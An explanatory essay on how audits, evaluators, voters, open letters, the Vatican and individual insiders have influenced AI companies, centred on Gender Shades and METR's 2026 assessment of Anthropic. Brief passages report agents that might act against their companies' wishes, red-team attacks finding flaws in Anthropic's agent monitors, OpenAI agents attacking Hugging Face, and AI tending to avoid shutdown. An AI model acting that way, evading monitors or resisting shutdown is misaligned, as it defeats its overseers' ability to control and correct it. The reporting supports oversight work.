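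Buolamwini and Gebru used programs available to any customer, and the companies had not disclosed their training data. The researchers needed expertise to know what to test, but they didn't need to build a better program. They weren't complete outsiders, though, since Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division.

They sent the three companies their paper in December 2017, and the companies' names became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, while Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named.

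| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The comparison is weaker than an experiment because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and all three companies the audit named improved most on the group it had singled out. The companies couldn't have trained their programs on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. The audit therefore probably caused much of the improvement.

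Raji and Buolamwini think naming several companies at once helped, because each risked looking worse than its competitors if it did nothing. Amodei hopes to create the same pressure with a race to the top, but in this case outsiders started it.

The second audit also found that IBM had made a misleading claim. The company had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it had counted only answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted all the answers and got 16.97%.

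The companies gave up little by fixing the problem, since a program that makes fewer mistakes on dark-skinned women is also more accurate overall. The audits are good evidence that outsiders can get a company to fix its product, but not that they can get it to give up revenue.

### Limits on police sales

Campaigners soon asked companies for a more expensive change, to stop selling face recognition to the police. Shareholders and civil rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in letters to Amazon and others. In December 2019 the American standards agency NIST added evidence from a different task, matching one photograph of a face to another. It tested 189 programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

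In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years by then, so the protests probably determined the timing, but the audits had given protesters and legislators a specific complaint. IBM and Microsoft had already acted on that complaint, though Amazon had disputed the 2019 results for its own program.

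The promises have had mixed results. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature for guessing a person's gender, which ended the practice *Gender Shades* had criticised instead of making it more accurate. But in 2023 IBM took a contract from the British Home Office that included face matching, and said that this did not conflict with its earlier commitment. Early in 2024, the press reported that the FBI had started a project with Amazon's image-recognition software. Amazon said its pause did not cover the project. Police could also buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had made no such promise.

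Laws have covered more of the face recognition market than sellers' voluntary promises, because a ban on police use applies to every seller rather than just one. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and several other American cities followed. The EU's AI Act heavily restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

### What METR established at Anthropic

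Outsiders can audit any product on sale, but they can't buy access to a frontier company's research records. In 2026, Anthropic gave such access to METR, the nonprofit that first proposed frontier safety frameworks. METR wanted to know whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, the process Amodei had named as his first reason for pacing the frontier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude.

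METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies on an index that combines many test scores. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

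Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's August risk report described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. A private version that METR read was less reassuring, because in it Anthropic considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

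METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's judgement that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The review may have hastened that announcement, though Anthropic based it on future models rather than the existing ones the review covered.

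METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the company's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It objected, for example, that Anthropic had drawn on a staff survey too small and crude to show much about the overall risk. Criticism from an evaluator that depends on a company for access is more convincing than its praise, because the evaluator has reason to be polite.

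### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know which kinds of evidence are missing, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down, but can't check the conclusion themselves.

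Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. This could be sincere, because a company that fears a race has good reason not to help others go faster. But a company that cared only about its competitive position would have removed the same passages, so the redactions don't reveal the motive.

Companies may be more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about misbehaving agents than evidence about how quickly their research is advancing. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies, including Anthropic, let METR assess whether AI agents working inside them might act against the companies' wishes. METR wrote that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

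METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic cancelled the check before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped outsiders judge how far Anthropic's place at the frontier serves safety research.

Evaluators have had more success at finding particular flaws. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published similar findings about OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs. As with *Gender Shades*, outsiders found a specific defect that the company also wanted to fix.

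### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic expanded METR's role in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, since it could not have done its November assessment if Anthropic had refused it access.

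The blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a building with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review that person's work.

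In its early years, METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under confidentiality agreements, then wrote that nobody should consider those models audited and that it had not provided meaningful oversight. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. An official who thinks the movement exaggerates the danger may discount METR's warnings for much the same reason he discounts Anthropic's.

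Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, previously worked on the safety of nuclear plants, where the public, through its regulators, decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West, argues that AI companies have replaced such thresholds with weaker ones of their own. If so, an evaluator that checks whether a company has crossed its own threshold isn't fully independent, even if it has no financial or personal ties to the company. METR's November review did this when it judged Anthropic by Anthropic's early warning threshold. But METR had few alternatives, because no regulator had set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

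The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that private verification can work yet, whoever does it. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Accounting rules are clear enough that an investor can rely on an auditor's verdict without seeing the invoices. But two competent AI evaluators could read the same records and disagree, so other researchers need to see the evidence too.

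A law could solve some of these problems by giving evaluators a right of access and letting a regulator, instead of the company, decide on redactions. It couldn't supply the missing science, but it would make evaluators less afraid of offending the companies they evaluate. This was a concern for METR, which acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

### Data centres, polls and a proposed ban

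Voters can sometimes stop a company without seeing any of its records. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which residents could judge without knowing how a language model works.

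These campaigns reached the adoption stage, and where a measure is binding, a local government can enforce it by refusing a permit. Before the vote, local opposition had already won concessions on schools and energy costs, which companies offered at the White House in September. But the measures concern where companies build. A town can't require a developer to test its models, and a company it turns away can try the next county. Frontier AI development would slow from a shortage of computing power only if very many places refused, and that would be a side effect of campaigns with a different aim.

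Opinion polls suggest that a wider campaign would find support. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Such figures help put AI on the agenda, and public fear was one reason for the White House Accord. But people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI may still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

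Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the public's worry about AI into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine *Reason* objected that the list of traits would criminalise AI that already exists. Writing a rule for a technology nobody has built yet takes technical knowledge, though legislators can hire people who have it.

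The bill has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, and at the end of the month Amodei asked for legal limits on the same thing. Casar didn't need a frontier company's permission to propose the ban, but support from a company it would bind should make it easier to pass.

### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. No frontier company announced a pause in response, and Musk launched xAI that July.

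The letter influenced the agenda. In April 2023, a group of European legislators that included Benifei called parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for the general models that other AI products are built on, and the final AI Act contains such rules. ChatGPT's popularity had already pushed them in that direction, so the letter was only part of the reason.

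In October 2025 the institute issued a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the total soon passed 100,000. A politician who repeated the demand could therefore point to supporters in both parties. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban less than a year later, but no country has adopted one.

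Both letters asked companies to give up their next product, but neither included a way to enforce this. The signatories included some of the world's best AI researchers, so a lack of expertise does not explain the letters' failure.

### The Vatican

The Catholic Church has no AI industry, but it has about 1.4 billion members and a long tradition of moral teaching. In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life published the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which Microsoft and IBM signed on the first day. It asks for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure, and for new regulation of facial recognition. Both companies limited their sales of facial recognition four months later, but the protests against police violence that June explain the timing much better.

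*Antiqua et nova*, a long statement of Vatican teaching published in January 2025, argues that AI performs tasks but doesn't understand as people do, so moral responsibility for what a machine does always remains with people. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said AI was one reason he chose his name. The previous Leo had defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution, and the new pope saw AI as a comparable challenge to human dignity and labour.

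The Vatican is good at getting attention. In June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address the leaders of the G7, and he urged them to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Vatican can also write norms and persuade companies to sign them, partly because it has no AI to sell. But it can't inspect their models or fine anyone, and the governments Francis addressed still have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

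### Principles that nobody enforces

Many sets of AI ethics principles already existed when the *Rome Call* appeared. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, and justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant and how to apply it. By 2023 Corrêa and colleagues had collected 200 such documents, the great majority of which had no legal force.

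An experiment suggests that ethical guidelines do little by themselves. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field, and asked some of them to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional body for computing. Those participants made much the same decisions as the others. The experiment tested only a brief reading of a code, so it doesn't show that training or discipline based on one would also fail. But most AI principles come with neither. Hagendorff, who compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), found that breaking them usually had no consequences.

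In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had this influence because Google needed their skills. The principles constrained Google for a time, but the pledge was voluntary, and the company removed it in February 2025.

Unenforced principles can still supply wording for a law. The EU, for example, took most of the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD, whose AI principles are not binding. The people who wrote those principles therefore had some influence on the Act years before anyone had to obey it.

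### What the successes share

| Effort | Furthest stage reached | Who could make companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis audits | Adoption by the named companies | Customers and the press |
| Limits on police sales | Enforcement where laws exist | Cities and the EU |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | A published check on the company's own threshold | Nobody outside the company |
| Votes on data centres | Adoption, with enforcement where binding | Local governments |
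| Opinion polls | Agenda | Nobody directly |
| Superintelligence bill | Writing | Congress, if it passes |
| 2023 and 2025 open letters | Agenda | Nobody |
| Vatican teaching | Writing, with some companies signing | Nobody |
| Voluntary ethics principles | Writing, with some companies signing | Usually nobody |

Evidence that others could check mattered in the audits because IBM and Microsoft could confirm the results and their customers could see which company was worse. It mattered less in the data-centre votes, where residents had the legal power to refuse and didn't have to convince the company. Outsiders seem to need good evidence most when they have no authority over the company and must persuade it or its customers.

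Allies inside a company can replace some of that authority. Google's employees got a weapons pledge that no outside campaigner could have forced, but they couldn't make it permanent. Allies can also supply evidence, as Anthropic's staff did in interviews with METR, though the company still decided what METR could publish.

How much a company must sacrifice to do what outsiders ask matters at least as much. Microsoft improved its product by fixing its errors on darker-skinned women, while a developer that obeyed the 2023 letter would have lost months to its rivals. Outsiders have won improvements that required little sacrifice with evidence and publicity alone. When they asked for a large sacrifice, most of the results that lasted were backed by law.

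## Does an individual need frontier experience to be heard?

Most outsiders who changed something in AI had an organisation, an electorate or a law behind them. A person speaking alone relies more on reputation, and working at a frontier company is one way to acquire it. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios reported in July 2026 that leadership of the campaign to slow AI down was passing from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to the AI companies' own founders and chief scientists. But people who have never trained a large model have also forced frontier companies to change.

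| Speaker | Knowledge | Independence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside a frontier company (Evan Hubinger) | Current and detailed | Low, because the company pays salary and shares | Limited by confidentiality |
| Leaves one (Geoffrey Hinton, Jacob Coxon) | Detailed, but soon out of date | Higher, though leavers may keep shares | Wide on opinions, narrow on company secrets |
| Pioneer working outside the companies (Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano) | Deep on the technology, patchy on unreleased models | High | Wide |
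| Critic who never built a frontier model | Strong on law, society or the people affected | Usually high | Wide, but with few secrets to reveal |

### Staying inside

Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On 9 September 2026 he responded to Coxon's resignation by publicly agreeing with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

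Hubinger would be one of the people writing his company's plan, so he is better placed than an outsider to know whether it has one. His admission that it doesn't is also easier to believe because it was awkward for his employer, which listed its shares ten weeks later. His estimate of 10% deserves less deference, because nobody has a reliable method for calculating that figure and working on today's models teaches a researcher a limited amount about the next ten years.

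Other insiders have had less freedom. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Until May of that year, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 now protects some employees in California who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it gives less help to those worried about other problems, such as a biased hiring tool.

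Employees can also try to change their own company's decisions. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI still accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording, though the protest may have contributed to the surveillance clause the company added in March.

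### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

More than a thousand insiders made a joint appeal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Their appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

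The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that xAI was conspicuously missing and reproduced a count for the other three leading employers.

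| Company | Share who signed | Employees listed on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatures by the evening of 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

These shares are weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Many people may not have seen the statement before the count, and LinkedIn's totals presumably include sales staff and lawyers. Mowshowitz thought far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed.

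Signing also took less courage than a reader might infer from the number of signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. The Google staff who protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018 were opposing their own employer, which is better evidence of independence. But a statement from several rivals counters the suspicion that one company is exaggerating to sell its product. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that agreement across so many bitter rivalries was a warning that deserved attention.

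So many people signed the statement partly because it was mild. Mowshowitz approved, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought it was "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares could be blunter because he didn't need hundreds of frontier employees to sign what he wrote.

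The day after publication, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. The government introduced its voluntary review of new models in early August but had been preparing it since June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

By then officials were using the insiders' warnings against them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on television that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to (凤凰网, citing Business Insider). David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted to discipline the companies through product liability instead of a system of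 government approval. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

The employees who signed the statement had already answered Kratsios by explaining that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. His reply is still politically effective, because a warning about a technology is harder to believe from someone who keeps building it. The employees helped put pacing on the agenda, but their expertise did not get them a policy. The White House Accord, signed two months after the statement, provided none of the tools they had asked for.

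### Leaving

Critics who work at AI companies can be told to stop building AI, but this objection does not apply to someone who has resigned. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and within a day Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development.

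Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. An insider is well placed to report that. He also argued that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, a view any citizen could hold with equal authority.

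Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the summer's hacking incidents. Amodei published his call for pacing four days later, but gave other reasons for it. Sanders had wanted AI regulation before Coxon resigned. At most, Coxon probably made these actions happen sooner and gave them a larger audience.

Hinton's departure was different because he was already famous for helping to invent the methods behind modern AI. When he left Google in May 2023, at 75, he said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, though he added that Google had acted responsibly. Later that month he joined Bengio, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

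Hinton lost little authority by giving up his access to Google, because his authority came from decades of published research. Coxon's came from recent inside experience and will fade as the companies change their methods. He also can't draw attention by resigning again, so if he wants influence in a few years, he will need to have done something else by then.

### Pioneers outside the companies

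Bengio has never worked for a frontier company, yet in July 2023 he testified at the same Senate hearing as Amodei. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and sat on the expert council behind the September strategy for Europe, as Rosenbacke and colleagues noted. Governments seem to value him because he knows the field and has no model to sell.

Fame doesn't settle which of a researcher's claims people should believe. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed that fear. A politician can therefore find an eminent pioneer on either side.

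Christiano's career is better evidence that frontier experience helps. At OpenAI he was one of the main developers of training AI from human feedback, which made chatbots usable. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. METR then supplied the idea of frontier safety frameworks, so that norm came from outside the companies, but partly from people who had learned the work inside one. In 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. He was still warning about the pace of AI when he went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*).

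California's recent AI legislation is a rough test of how much such reputations matter. Hinton and Bengio both supported SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then sought advice from three people outside the frontier companies: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads a foreign policy think tank. In their June 2025 report, they recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, and the state enacted much of this in SB 53 three months later.

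That is a fairly clear case of people without current frontier experience shaping a law that binds frontier companies. They succeeded where two better-known researchers had failed, probably because the governor had asked for their advice and they recommended less than those researchers had.

### Critics who never built a frontier model

Lawyers and their clients can sometimes force a company to act without persuading it. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying pirated books. The judge ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The writers didn't need to know how to train a model, because the court could order Anthropic to disclose what it had done. They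 didn't win everything, since Anthropic could still train models on books it had bought.

Not knowing how a system works can even strengthen a legal case against it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that combined citizens' records to flag possible welfare fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two authors had sued. The judges ruled the program unlawful partly because the government refused to reveal how it assessed risk, so nobody could check the results for discrimination.

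These critics depend on a harm that has already come to light or a right that already exists. They would struggle to discover a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and courts can't hear a case about a danger nobody has noticed.

### Whom people believe about AI

Surveys suggest that company heads are among the least trusted speakers on AI and academics among the most trusted. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Between 76% and 82% had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public's interest, while about a third had little or no confidence in governments or companies. CARMA, which analyses media coverage, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators on AI but were among the least trusted.

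More recent American evidence supports the same conclusion. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters doubt that the heads of AI companies will put society's interests first. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year.

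Work published by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2025 found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though opinion on AI was less political. People were uneasy about unintended consequences. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that supporters of the two main parties differ in whether they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

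People trust some governments more than others to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU came first although it hosts no frontier company, so trust evidently doesn't depend only on who has the best models.

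Surveys like these rarely separate a company's scientists from its chief executive, so they can't show whether the public would believe Hubinger more than Amodei. An experiment could test this by giving people the same message under different names. Meijuan Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a similar experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and rated its credibility. Half the groups read about visible risks and half about invisible ones, which left about 53 people in each of the twelve groups. That is enough to detect large differences between sources but not small ones.

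All of this concerns trust, and a trusted speaker may still have no effect on policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but Congress has not passed a law establishing them.

Schiff and Schiff (2023) came closer to measuring influence on policymakers in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed 7,355 American state legislators and recorded who followed the links or signed up for an event. Stories about AI attracted as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than a neutral message. This counts against the idea that only technical authority gets a legislator's attention. But clicks and sign-ups don't show how a legislator would vote, and because the same think tank sent every message, the experiment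 didn't test whether an insider would have done better.

### Should someone who cares about AI ethics join a frontier company?

The main argument for joining a frontier company is access. Someone who studies a model's internals needs the model, and a company may keep its most capable models internal for months before anyone else can use them. An employee can also object to a plan before it becomes a product. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers these jobs potentially very valuable, but warns that some could do substantial harm. The role matters a great deal, since Coxon's job was to make models more capable and Hubinger's is to make them safer.

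Access is different from authority, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and note that different people hold them. Most employees can't stop a release. Someone who joins a company to restrain it may learn exactly what is wrong but be unable to do anything about it, which was roughly Coxon's complaint.

The second argument against joining is that the job may change the person. Anthropic's employees held very valuable shares by the November listing, which gave them a financial reason not to believe that the company should slow down. A newcomer surrounded by clever, well-meaning people who think the company must stay ahead will also probably find that idea more reasonable after a year. Hubinger's candour shows that some people resist this pressure, but not how many. And if everyone who worries about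 conforming stays away from the company, its staff will hear from fewer dissenters.

Other employers may need the same people more than frontier companies do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety job at a frontier company is worth 5 units to the public and a job at a regulator is worth 1. If the company's next choice would do the job 90% as well, taking it adds only 0.5 units, while taking a regulator job that would otherwise stay empty adds 1. But if the company's next choice is only 60% as good, perhaps because that person cares less about safety, joining the company adds 2. The better choice therefore depends largely on who would otherwise take the job, which an applicant can seldom know.

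Some evidence suggests that other organisations need more people with technical skills. METR used a very small team to assess the pace of research at Anthropic. In a 2025 survey by the privacy association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, 77% of more than 670 professionals said their organisations were working on AI governance, but about half of those doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. Many organisations may therefore lack people who can test a system themselves.

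Organisations that use AI also make ethical decisions that its developers never see, such as whether a nurse can overrule the program that ranks a hospital's patients. American bank regulators recognised this problem in 2011 and told banks to have informed people, independent of a model's builders, challenge any model the bank relies on, including models it buys. An expert in such a post may be able to stop a harmful use within a week, but can't slow frontier development.

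A person can also work at a frontier lab first and then leave to work outside. Christiano learned the work at OpenAI and used it outside, where the skills that METR's later influence depended on were scarce. This route is most attractive for people early in their careers, if they leave before the money or their colleagues make leaving too hard.

### Knowing how a system works and knowing what is fair

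Requiring technical skill to join the debate may confuse two kinds of knowledge. An engineer can explain why a program rejected a loan application, but that expertise doesn't settle whether the rejection was fair. The usual reply is that ethical advice is worthless if it rests on false beliefs about the technology. Both points are right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A bank uses a program to refuse applicants who are likely to default. In each of two groups, the program refuses 80% of the applicants who would default, and 80% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted.

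| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Defaulters the program refuses | 40 | 16 |
| Good borrowers the program refuses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program treats the groups equally by the first two measures, yet a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that if groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three measures. An ethicist who demanded all three would be asking for the impossible. But neither the proof nor greater engineering skill can determine which kind of equality the bank should give up.

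Journalists at ProPublica started the argument in this case by investigating a program that courts used to predict reoffending. A year later, a university statistician supplied the technical premise. None of them needed experience at a frontier company to be heard.

Critics do sometimes get the technology wrong. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words without reference to meaning. The paper's warnings about biased training data and persuasive nonsense have held up well. But a legislator who relied on its description of language models would have had little reason to prepare for models that break into other companies' computers.

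Technical experts can also be wrong or uninformed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Skill at building AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has studied a particular risk. Field also tested how participants reacted to texts by different writers, but the texts made different arguments, so this part of the study can't separate the effect of the writer from that of the argument.

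It would be a mistake to replace a technical requirement for being heard with a philosophical one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Philosophers may be better at spotting a bad argument, but that doesn't give them the right to choose for everyone else.

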